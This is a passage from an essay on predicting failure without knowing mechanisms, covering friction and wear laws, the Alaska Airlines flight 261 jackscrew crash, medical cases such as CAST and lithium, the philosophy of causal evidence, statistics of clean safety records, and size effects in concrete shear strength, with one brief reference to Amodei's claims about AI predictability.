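Suppose a steel block with a hardness of 2 gigapascals (GPa) presses down with a force of 100 newtons. Its true contact area is 100 ÷ 2,000,000,000 square metres, or 0.05 square millimetres. If the base measures 10 square centimetres, only one part in 20,000 of it touches the surface below. Turning the block onto a smaller side changes neither the load nor the hardness, so the true contact area stays the same. Doubling the load doubles that area. Bowden and Tabor supported this by passing a current between metal surfaces and finding that the electrical resistance depended on the load but hardly at all on the apparent area.

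They proposed that the metals weld together at these points and that friction is the force needed to shear the welds. If the welds have a shear strength s, the friction is s × N/H and the coefficient is s/H. A metal's shear strength is about a fifth of its hardness, so this predicts a coefficient of about 0.2 for almost any clean metal, but measured values in air are often between 0.5 and 1. In a vacuum, where no fresh oxide can form, clean metals may seize completely.

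Tabor later explained much of the gap. The sideways pull adds to the stress on metal that the load has already brought to its limit, so the junctions spread and the true area grows. In a simple version, the metal yields when p² + 25q² = H², where p is the pressure on the junction and q is the sideways stress. If the bond between the surfaces is a fraction c as strong as the metal, the coefficient becomes

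μ = c ÷ (5√(1 − c²))

| Strength of bond compared with metal | Coefficient without growth | Coefficient with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 1.40 |

This explains why clean metals have high friction and why a trace of grease reduces it so much. But it also makes the coefficient almost impossible to predict. The calculated value more than doubles as the junction's strength rises from 95 to 99 per cent of the metal's, and nobody knows the strength of a real junction, with its oxide, moisture and dirt, that precisely.

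Bowden and Tabor's account also had trouble explaining why friction stays proportional to load on surfaces that have slid over each other many times. The bumps on these surfaces should already have flattened, after which they would spring back when the load came off. Eight times the load on a single springy bump gives only four times the contact area, so friction would not be proportional to load. In 1966 James Greenwood and J. B. P. Williamson showed that when a surface has many bumps of random heights, the total contact area still grows almost in proportion to the load. A heavier load enlarges the existing contacts but also creates new, small ones, so the average contact stays about the same size. The rule therefore does not depend on whether the bumps flatten permanently.

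Friction rises in proportion to load only when the true area of contact is a small part of the apparent area. The proportionality fails when soft rubber fills the hollows in a smooth surface, or when the enormous pressures used to shape metal squeeze two surfaces together almost everywhere.

### Archard's law

In 1953 the British engineer John Archard published a similar rule for wear:

V = K × N × L ÷ H

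Here V is the volume of material lost, L is the sliding distance, H is the hardness of the softer surface and K is a pure number called the *wear coefficient*. The reasoning assumes that Bowden and Tabor's true area consists of junctions of width d. Each time the surfaces slide a distance d, the old junctions break and new ones form. If every junction shed a particle about as wide as itself, the volume lost per metre of sliding would equal the true area, N/H, regardless of d. Real surfaces lose much less, and K corrects for this. *Analytical Model of the Evolution of Surface Topography During Sliding Wear* (2025) describes K as the probability that a junction produces debris.

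For the steel block, a load of 100 newtons over 1,000 metres at a hardness of 2 GPa gives

100 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.00005 cubic metres

or 50,000 cubic millimetres, multiplied by K. If K is 10⁻⁴, the block loses 5 cubic millimetres. Spread over a patch of one square centimetre, that is a layer 0.05 millimetres deep, which would matter in a precise machine. If K is 10⁻⁷, the loss is 0.005 cubic millimetres and the layer is a thousand times thinner.

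Both values are realistic. *Rubber Wear* (2025), a review that also covers metals, reports measured coefficients from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹. It finds that wear is usually proportional to load and distance once the surfaces have run in, but that the coefficient's size still needs a physical explanation. K depends on both materials and any lubricant between them, so a value measured for oiled steel on bronze can't be used for the same metals when dry. K can also jump when a heavier load moves the surfaces from mild to severe wear.

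The law can still help a designer who does not know K. *Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage* (2026) redesigned a walking mechanism to reduce wear in its pin joints, using only a rough value of K for steel on steel. The calculated wear per step fell by 56 per cent. If the true coefficient were ten times smaller, both designs would last ten times as long and the improvement would still be 56 per cent. The comparison holds only if the redesign leaves the materials, lubrication and type of wear unchanged, and the designer still cannot calculate when a pin will need replacing.

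### From atoms to wear particles

Physicists can now measure friction almost atom by atom. In 1987 Mathew Mate and his colleagues at IBM dragged a fine tungsten tip across graphite and found that the friction rose and fell with the spacing of the surface atoms. In 2004 Martin Dienwiebel's group in the Netherlands slid a tiny graphite flake over graphite. Friction was high when the two patterns of atoms lined up, which happened every 60 degrees, and nearly vanished in between. These results fit a model that Ludwig Prandtl published in 1928. In his model, an atom catches in a dip, stretches its bonds, then slips and shakes its neighbours, which turns the stored energy into heat. Machine parts are harder to analyse because they touch at many places at once, usually through layers of oxide and dirt.

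Wear took longer to explain. When researchers simulated colliding asperities atom by atom, the bumps generally changed shape without shedding the particles that Archard's argument requires, according to *Breakdown of Reye's theory in nanoscale wear* (2022). In 2016 Ramin Aghababaei, Derek Warner and Jean-François Molinari found that junctions smaller than a critical length smear out, while larger ones break off as debris. Earlier simulations had mostly used junctions below that length.

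The critical length comes from comparing two energies. The elastic energy stored in a strained junction grows with its volume, or d³, while the energy needed to crack it loose grows with the area of the crack, or d². Doubling the width therefore gives a junction eight times the energy but requires only four times as much to break it off. The two are equal at a width of roughly

d* = wG/s²

where w is the energy needed to create a square metre of crack, G is the material's stiffness in shear and s is the strength of the junction. (The exact value also depends on the junction's shape.) If a lubricant halves the strength of the junctions, the critical length quadruples, so fewer of them are big enough to shed anything.

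Ernest Rabinowicz made a similar energy argument in 1958, but *Adhesive wear mechanisms in the presence of weak interfaces* (2019) points out that it did not describe how the bumps collide. Later simulations that treat the material as continuous, rather than as separate atoms, also produce a critical size, but *A criterion for critical junctions in elastic-plastic adhesive wear* (2021) reports that the junction's shape and the material's ductility matter too. Another extension may explain the jump to severe wear. *Adhesive wear and interaction of tangentially loaded micro-contacts* (2019) reports that junctions lying close together can break off as one large particle, and a heavier load brings more of them close together.

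Deriving a wear coefficient from a single junction is harder. *A parameter-free mechanistic model of the adhesive wear process of rough surfaces* (2020) attempts it without fitted constants. It counts how many junctions on a rough surface grow to the critical size as sliding continues, and treats each as a new particle. This improves on treating K as an unexplained probability, but the model ignores the material that existing particles pick up as they roll between the surfaces. Loose debris can also scratch the surfaces or protect them.

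Experiments on several metals have since raised doubts about whether most debris comes directly from junctions. *Role of transfer films and interfacial cracking in metallic sliding wear* (2026) argues that metal first moves from one surface to the other and builds up a film, which later sheds flakes. The wear rate would then depend on how well the film sticks and how cracks spread beneath it. Archard's law could still hold, since a K of 10⁻⁷ already implies that hardly any junctions shed a particle. But a theory that correctly predicts when a single junction breaks might still give the wrong wear rate, because the debris would form later, when the film flakes.

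### What now counts as explained

For most hard surfaces, the two classical rules of friction count as explained. The true contact area is tiny and grows with the load, regardless of the apparent area. This also explains the form of Archard's law, and the critical length explains well, at least in simulations, why some junctions shed debris and others smear. But nobody can yet reliably calculate the friction coefficient μ or the wear coefficient K for an ordinary pair of machine parts from the properties of their materials. Even new theories take K as an input. *A multiscale model of friction considering the influence of third-body wear particles* (2025), for example, uses it in Archard's law to set how fast debris forms.

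### Designing for wear

Engineers therefore measure K on a test rig, for example by pressing a pin against a rotating disc and weighing the pin before and after. The test has to use the same materials, lubricant, temperature and pressure as the machine. Pressing harder to finish sooner may cause severe wear that would never occur in the machine, or overheat a lubricant that would otherwise have worked.

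A lubricant can also remove much of the problem. In 1883 Beauchamp Tower, who was testing railway bearings in London, drilled a hole in the top of one and found that oil forced out the plugs he put in it. Osborne Reynolds explained in 1886 that the turning axle drags oil into the narrowing gap, which raises the pressure enough to lift the load. Flow in such a thin film is usually laminar, so engineers can calculate the film's thickness from the basic equations and choose a speed and an oil that keep the metal surfaces apart. But the surfaces still touch when the machine starts and stops, and may touch all the time in slow, heavily loaded parts, so designers still depend on measured coefficients for these conditions.

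Where wear is unavoidable, designers choose which part will wear. Brake pads are softer than the disc and cheaper to replace, and some have a metal tab that squeals when the pad is thin. Designers estimate the wear rate from tests, decide how much material the part can safely lose, and schedule inspections well before it reaches that limit.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) that the plane crashed because a nut in the tail had worn until its threads sheared off.

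The nut helped to hold the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail that keeps the aircraft level. A motor adjusted the stabiliser by turning a long steel screw inside the nut, which was made of a softer metal, aluminium bronze. *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) web page, describes the nut as the intended "wear point". Mechanics had to grease the screw regularly and measure the *end play*, the gap between the threads of the screw and the nut. This gap grew as the nut wore, so it served as the warning measurement.

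The manufacturer, Douglas, originally expected the assembly to last 30,000 flight hours and did not recommend regular wear checks. The DC-9, an earlier aircraft with the same design, entered service in 1965, and airlines soon reported six nuts wearing about six times as fast as expected. Douglas found signs that airlines were not greasing the assemblies as instructed. It ran full-scale tests, hardened the screw and introduced the end play check, with a limit of 40 thousandths of an inch, or about a millimetre. In laboratory tests of the new screws, the nut lost about 1 thousandth of an inch per 1,000 flight hours. In a 1991 survey, airlines reported averages of 1.1 thousandths for the DC-9 and 1.3 for the MD-80 family, which included the MD-83, so the tests had predicted wear well for greased nuts.

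Alaska Airlines did this maintenance less and less often. It greased the screw every 500 flight hours in 1987 but only about every 2,550 from 1996. Between 1985 and 1996 it lengthened the interval between end play checks from 5,000 hours to about 9,550, beyond the manufacturer's limit of 7,200. The FAA approved the last of these extensions, which the airline had supported with maintenance records from five aircraft without considering the end play check separately. The manufacturer had meanwhile raised its recommended greasing interval from 600–900 hours to 3,600 without consulting its design engineers.

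At the accident aircraft's last check, in September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured an end play of 40 thousandths, exactly at the limit, and planned to replace the nut. A later shift measured again, got 33 five times, and returned the aircraft to service. The next check was not due until March 2000. By the time of the crash, the NTSB estimated, total wear had reached 133 thousandths. It calculated an average rate of 12 thousandths per 1,000 hours since the check, twelve times the expected rate. (An increase of 100 over the "nearly 9,000" hours flown gives a figure closer to 11.)

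The table shows how long a nut would take to wear from 33 thousandths to two important levels if the rate were steady.

| Wear level (thousandths of an inch) | At 1 per 1,000 hours | At 12 per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40, the limit for replacement | 7,000 hours | 580 hours |
| 93, when the threads begin to slip | 60,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

Even at the expected rate, the nut would have worn past the limit before the next check, 9,550 hours later. It would still have been far from failure, with a safety margin that depended on the grease.

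The investigators commissioned more than 50 wear tests to find out what had gone wrong. In these tests, the new grease that Alaska Airlines blamed protected the metal better than the old one. Water, de-icing fluid and cold made little difference. The wear rate rose sharply, by up to ten times, only when the metals ran dry. On the recovered screw, the investigators found no working grease where it had turned in the nut, and the nut's grease passage contained a dry, claylike residue. The mechanic who last greased it thought the job took about an hour, whereas the manufacturer's documents implied more than four.

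The long greasing interval cannot be the whole explanation. US Airways also greased its screws every 2,500 hours and had no reportable problems in 62 aircraft of this type, while Alaska had six among its 34, according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reported that an FAA spokeswoman defended the intervals the agency had approved as "well within industry norms". But a long interval can work well at an airline that does the job properly and still be dangerous at one that sometimes does not. If mechanics grease a part every 500 hours and miss once, the old grease only has to last 1,000 hours. If they grease it every 2,550 hours and miss once, it has to last more than 5,000.

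The end play check also gave poor warning of wear. The NTSB found that errors could be as large as 30 thousandths of an inch in either direction, three-quarters of the replacement limit. Alaska Airlines' in-house tool sometimes read up to 5 thousandths too low, although investigators could not establish whether it had affected the 1997 result.

The design also lacked an effective backup. The nut had two separate threads so that one could carry the load if the other broke, but both turned on the same screw with the same grease, and they wore away together. This was a *common-cause failure*, in which a shared flaw makes several parts fail together.

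Nobody needed a better theory of wear to know that dry metal wears faster, and Douglas had seen it happen to these nuts in the 1960s. As at Ferrybridge, the tests had produced reasonable results for the conditions they covered. But they covered only a greased nut, and the airline was no longer making sure that the nut was greased.

After the crash, the FAA required greasing every 650 hours and end play checks every 2,000. The NTSB doubted this was enough, because two nuts on a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9 had worn at 15 and 8 thousandths of an inch per 1,000 hours after grit from a cleaning process got into the grease. At the higher rate, a nut just within the limit at one check would reach about 69 thousandths by the next and 99 thousandths by the one after, past the point where the threads begin to slip. Because some other unexpected cause might wear a nut even faster, the NTSB also asked the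 FAA to require, if practicable, a backup mechanism to prevent disaster if the threads failed completely.

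## Not knowing the mechanism and not having a predictive law

Douglas's engineers could not have used the properties of steel and bronze to calculate how fast flight 261's nut would wear, but their tests predicted the rate well for a greased nut. People who say that nobody understands a technology often fail to distinguish between not knowing the mechanism, which is the steps by which a cause produces its effect, and not having a predictive law. Without a predictive law, people cannot say in advance what will happen, even if they can explain it afterwards.

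People can have a predictive law without knowing the mechanism, or know the mechanism without having a predictive law. An anaesthetist knows what concentration of isoflurane keeps most patients still, but not how the drug removes consciousness. An engineer may know why clean metals stick together and still be unable to calculate their coefficient of friction. A psychiatrist starting a course of ECT has neither an agreed mechanism nor a rule for predicting whether the patient will recover. Engineers have both a mechanism and a predictive law for laminar flow in a pipe.

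Amodei therefore cannot conclude that a model's harmful behaviour is unpredictable just because developers do not understand its mechanisms. The conclusion also depends on whether a predictive rule exists, what it predicts and where people have tested it.

### The six cases compared

In the two engineering rows, "benefit" means the ordinary effect that designers calculate, and "harm" means the way it leads to failure.

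| Case | Mechanism of benefit | Mechanism of harm | Quantitative empirical law | Known tested range | Prediction for the individual instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | Unknown, with many candidates | Fractures understood; memory loss not | Partial: with right unilateral electrodes, benefit rises with dose relative to seizure threshold | Up to about six times the threshold; little evidence on lasting benefit | Poor |
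| Paracetamol | Disputed | Liver damage understood | Treatment line for overdoses; only average results for pain | One overdose at a known time; some kinds of pain | Good for the risk after an overdose, poor for pain relief |
| Lithium | Unknown | Build-up in the blood understood; long-term damage less so | Blood level equals intake divided by clearance | Levels of about 0.6 to 1.2 mmol/l | Good for blood level once measured, poor for mood |
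| General anaesthesia | Some targets known; loss of consciousness unexplained | Mostly understood | MAC and the Meyer–Overton rule | Ordinary inhaled agents, with known exceptions | Fair, and staff can adjust the dose |
| Turbulent flow | Equations known; averages not derived | Mostly understood | Colebrook's formula | Ordinary fluids over a wide range of Reynolds numbers | Good for a pipe's pressure loss, poor for single eddies |
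| Friction and wear | Contact explained; coefficients not | Partly understood | F = μN and Archard's law | The materials, lubricant and loads tested | Good only if conditions match the test |

The Meyer–Overton rule of general anaesthesia remains accurate even though its original explanation has been abandoned. However, it does not accurately predict how individual patients will respond. Even at 1.3 times the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), about 1 patient in 20 would move, and the rule cannot identify which one.

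For friction and wear, engineers know the form of the law but have to measure its constant. Archard's law could hold equally well for a greased nut and a dry one, but with very different wear coefficients. Anyone using such a law therefore has to keep checking that the constant still applies.

The equations for turbulent flow are known, but nobody has derived its average behavior from them, so designers still measure friction, much as they measure wear. Engineers can also solve the equations by computer for a particular smooth pipe to check a formula under conditions that nobody has measured. Psychiatrists have no comparable way to calculate how a seizure will affect a patient's mood.

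Lithium has a rule for setting the dose but no explanation of its effect. Unlike most empirical laws, the formula for its blood level has a known mechanism, but it predicts only that level, not whether the treatment will work. Of two patients at 0.7 mmol/l, one may stay well for years while the other relapses. Doctors also have a weaker rule of this type for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), where they set the dose by the patient's seizure threshold.

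Doctors understand how a paracetamol overdose causes harm, but not how the drug relieves pain. Knowing the mechanism of harm led them to an antidote, but they still need an empirical treatment line to decide which patients should receive it.

### Cartwright on describing and explaining

In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* (1980), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that scientific theories have two separate functions, to state what is true and to explain it, although people usually assume that a true description of nature will also explain it. In her 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, she defended phenomenological laws as descriptions of real situations and denied that fundamental laws describe them truly. For example, the law of gravitation by itself gives the wrong total force between two electrically charged bodies. To explain a real situation, physicists build a simplified model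 from which they can derive the phenomenological law.

The Meyer–Overton rule supports her separation of the two functions, because researchers could replace lipids with protein pockets in the explanation without changing the rule. Turbulence fits her view less well. Direct simulation of flow in a smooth pipe gives almost the same friction factor as the fitted formula, so the fundamental equations describe this flow about as accurately as the phenomenological law does.

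Phenomenological laws do not always hold either. For example, Colebrook's formula fails when someone adds a polymer to the water. Cartwright later argued that even a true law of basic physics need not hold everywhere. The empirical laws in the table are likewise incomplete without the range over which they were tested.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Russo and Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, because a correlation can also result from chance, bias or a common cause. Williamson's *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019) gives the example of mobile phones. Two large studies linked heavy use to certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer found only weak evidence of any mechanism. The agency considered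 chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not treat causation as established.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, replied that good comparative studies can be enough without a mechanism. His examples include general anaesthesia, aspirin, and deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes suppress tremors. He also argued that waiting for a mechanism can lead to deaths. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that disinfecting doctors' hands reduced deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain them.

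Williamson says that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and that Howick has misread it as requiring knowledge of the mechanism's details. Enough good trials can provide this evidence by ruling out chance, bias and the other explanations of a correlation. If the thesis did require a known mechanism, nobody could claim to have established that lithium prevents relapses, which would be hard to accept after the 1970 trial, in which only patients switched to a placebo relapsed.

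This reply preserves the thesis but makes it much less demanding. Howick objects that it is circular to infer a mechanism from a trial's result and then count that mechanism as further support for the result. In *Mechanistic evidence* (2011), Illari distinguishes several versions of the thesis and defends only two weaker ones. The medical cases support her conclusion. They refute the demand for a known mechanism, while requiring only that some mechanism exist adds little when the trials are already good.

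Evidence about mechanisms adds more when a mechanism seems impossible. In 2001, Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial in which someone prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Fevers and hospital stays had been shorter in the prayer group. Williamson rejects the result because science has no place for a mechanism that works backwards in time. Howick thinks the trial's faults are reason enough to reject it, since the differences were tiny and may have come from measuring many outcomes. Williamson's reason is more convincing, because few people would accept the result even if a larger trial repeated it.

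Howick and Williamson agree more about treatments with a well-understood mechanism and a large effect. Howick thinks doctors hardly needed a trial to learn that shrinking a goitre, a swollen thyroid that presses on the windpipe, would help patients breathe. Williamson cites a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies with failing lungs. It appeared to raise survival from about 20 to 80 per cent, yet researchers still ran randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died. Acetylcysteine for paracetamol poisoning also has a known mechanism and a very large effect.

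### A plausible mechanism that misled doctors

A mechanism can also give false confidence. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors wrongly expected them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Some of them were in a part of the trial that tested a third drug, moricizine. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

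| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The investigators later also stopped the moricizine part because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public record.

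The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, the first step of the proposed mechanism, in everyone the investigators randomised, yet more of the treated patients died. Doctors had wrongly expected that suppressing the beats would improve survival. When the investigators published the final results, they still did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths, but they could conclude without knowing this that such patients should stop taking them.

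Having both kinds of evidence does not prevent such mistakes either. Howick gives the example of hormone replacement therapy, which doctors once thought protected women from heart disease. Observational studies found less heart disease among women who took it, and the mechanism was plausible because oestrogen improves blood fats and widens blood vessels. But a large randomised trial in 2002 found more heart disease and strokes among women who took it. Some researchers think the treatment may still protect women in their fifties, since most women in the trial were older.

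### Where a law stops holding

CAST also tested a limited range of patients, and its investigators wrote that they did not know whether the results applied to others who might need such drugs. Those who side with Russo and Williamson can reasonably reply that knowing a mechanism can help show where a result or a law will stop holding. Data from inside the tested range are not enough to show this, because different rules can fit the same data and still disagree outside that range.

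Two formulas for friction in smooth pipes show the problem. In 1913 Heinrich Blasius fitted the friction factor with f = 0.3164/Re^(1/4). Prandtl's later formula is 1/√f = 2 log₁₀(Re√f) − 0.8.

| Reynolds number | Blasius | Prandtl |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0309 |
| 100,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0180 |
| 35 million | 0.0041 | 0.0068 |

Below 100,000, an engineer could use either formula. At 35 million, the measured value is about 0.0070, so Blasius's formula is about 40 per cent too low, while Prandtl's is only about 3 per cent too low. More precise measurements at low speeds might have favoured one of the two, but someone could always write another formula that fits the data inside the range and fails outside it.

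Prandtl's formula did better because it drew on his argument about how speed rises away from the wall. But that argument was incomplete. Zagarola and Smits found clear evidence of his expected logarithmic pattern only above a Reynolds number of about 400,000. *A new friction factor relationship for fully developed pipe flow*, a later analysis of the Princeton data, calls Prandtl's constants unsuitable for extrapolation and replaces them with new ones that match the measurements to within 0.5 per cent. Prandtl's partial theory made extrapolation much better, but engineers still needed measurements.

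The mechanism that reveals a treatment's limits is often different from the one that makes it work. Doctors can tell that a low-salt diet will affect the lithium dose a patient needs because they know how the kidneys handle lithium. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials with patients aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it widely. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that doctors should have suspected this danger because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers.

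Howick and his colleagues nevertheless doubt that mechanisms can usually justify applying a result to new patients. Knowledge of the body is often incomplete, as it was before CAST, and a drug can have opposite effects in different people. They also discuss what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To apply a result from rats to humans, researchers first have to show that the mechanism works the same way in humans, but if they learn enough about humans to show this, they may no longer need the rats. Steel answers that they need to compare only the steps most likely to differ. Howick and his colleagues reply that researchers can't be sure they have found all those steps.

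Williamson gives examples from IARC where the comparison was useful. The agency concluded that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and smoke, causes cancer in humans, although no study had measured both people's exposure to it and their rates of cancer. It relied on strong animal studies and good evidence that the mechanism was similar in humans. For d-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, it refused to extrapolate to humans from tumours in male rats, because the damage depended on a protein found only in male rats.

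Refusing to extend a result to a new group is usually easier to justify than extending it, because one important difference is enough to make the result doubtful, while a similarity supports extending it only if no other mechanism interferes. But a refusal can also be wrong. In 2000 IARC lowered its cancer rating for DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, because it thought the mechanism behind liver tumours in rats and mice was irrelevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. When doctors don't have reliable knowledge of the mechanism, Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment to new groups slowly and adjusting it based on what they observe.

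## What kept these practices safe enough

Howick and his colleagues suggest introducing a treatment slowly and adjusting it, which means relying on a record of use instead of a theory. People defend most of the six practices the same way, on the grounds that millions have used them for decades and serious harm has been rare. How much such a record proves depends on its size, whether past uses resemble the next one, and whether anyone would have noticed the harm.

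### What a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a product has the same small chance p of causing a serious failure, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore

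p ≈ 3/n

If a practice has been used n times without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, and reaching a bound of 1 in a million takes three million. A single failure among the n uses raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record can't show that it is.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices and reports every failure. If people report only one failure in ten, a record with no reports gives a bound of 30/n. People take enough paracetamol to make up for this underreporting. They take tens of billions of doses a year, so a harm that followed one dose in a million would affect tens of thousands of people, and doctors could hardly miss it if it appeared within an hour of the dose.

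Few engineered systems have records that long. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that catastrophic failure conditions in airliners occur less than once in a billion hours. The paper does not treat this as excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But under the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

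They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer already believes and updates it. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. To be much more confident, people need good reasons from outside the test. In older kinds of engineering, one such reason is a well-understood theory of how the design behaves. People who lack a theory therefore need a longer record to reach the same confidence.

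Longer testing also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

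### When past uses stop counting

The calculation fails if the product changes. Repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, so a repaired program needs a long new run before anyone can trust the repair. A few earlier successes by the same makers are weak evidence that the new version is good. If a method has produced n good products out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one is good at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The calculation also fails if the product stays the same but its conditions of use change, as happened with the nut on flight 261 when the airline greased it less often.

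Failures with a shared cause are a second problem. Engineers often install two components so that one can take over if the other fails. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same job, and each program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together on 1 input in a million. But suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each program independently fails on a tenth of these, and neither fails on the rest. Each still fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall, but they fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

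Common-cause failure also makes a record look longer than it is. Running a million copies of a program on the same input tests it only once. If a thousand roofs of one design stand through the same mild winter, that is little evidence that they would stand through a hard one.

Delayed harm also shortens the record, because n can include only uses old enough for the harm to have appeared. If a drug damages the kidneys after ten years and a million people have taken it for five years, n is zero for that kind of damage.

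*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing. One response is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, which never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is called on. To reach a lower overall risk, a plant needs separate safety systems as well.

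### Concrete beams deeper than the tests

Concrete beam design shows what can happen when engineers extend an empirical law beyond its tested range. A loaded beam can crack diagonally and slide apart along the crack, which engineers call a shear failure. Steel bars called stirrups cross the path of such cracks and hold the two sides together. Stirrups slow construction, so designers often leave them out of thick slabs and rely on the concrete alone.

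In the 1950s the US Air Force built warehouses to a common design at many bases. On 17 August 1955, about 370 square metres of roof at a depot in Shelby, Ohio, collapsed under its own weight alone. Staff had noticed severe cracks two weeks earlier and propped up the girder. In September 1956, part of another roof fell at a base in Georgia, even though that warehouse had extra steel. A UNC Charlotte case study reports that the design, materials and workmanship met the standards of the time. Jacob Feld, an engineer who studied the collapses, blamed the roof's weight combined with tension that built up as the concrete shrank and the temperature changed. The expansion joints should have relieved this tension, but they had locked. Other warehouses built to the same plans survived because their joints worked.

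The Air Force stopped building such warehouses until it had a new design, and strengthened the existing ones with steel straps. Anderson (1957), in *Rigid Frame Failures*, wrote that the way concrete carries shear was "not fully understood". The American Concrete Institute (ACI), which writes the main US code for concrete buildings, adopted a new shear formula in 1963. In simplified form, it was

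V = v × b × d

where V is the shear force the concrete can carry, b is the beam's width and d is its depth down to the main steel bars. The strength per unit of area, v, depended on the concrete, the steel and the loading, but not on the beam's size. A beam twice as deep but otherwise similar should therefore carry twice the force. The tests behind the formula used beams with an average depth of only 340 millimetres, according to Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*.

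Kani (1967), in *How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?*, compared similar beams 6, 12, 24 and 48 inches deep. The safety factor of the largest was about 40 per cent lower than that of the smallest. However, Taylor (1972) found only a small effect of size when he modelled the beams correctly. More than thirty years later, *ACI 318 Structural Concrete Building Code* still questioned the need for a size factor, arguing that other rules in the code's 2005 edition largely excluded the kinds of beam that had failed below their calculated strength.

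The argument lasted so long partly because few people had tested large beams. *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength* (Yu, Le and colleagues, 2015) examined a database of 784 tests, in which 87 per cent of the beams were less than 508 millimetres deep. The large beams also tended to have much less steel for their size, so a simple comparison of large and small beams mixed the effect of size with that of the amount of steel.

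In Toronto, Collins and colleagues tested a concrete strip 4 metres deep, which represented a slice of a very thick slab. Before the test, they invited engineers to predict its failure load. Half of the 66 predictions were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. The part without stirrups failed at 685 kilonewtons, whereas ACI's 2014 code predicted 2,615. The table compares this test with others in the same series, all without stirrups. A figure below 1 means the member was weaker than the code predicted.

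| Depth to the steel | Measured strength ÷ US prediction | Measured strength ÷ Canadian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 110 mm | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 264 mm | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| 925 mm | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 1,890 mm | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 3,840 mm | 0.38 | 1.01 |

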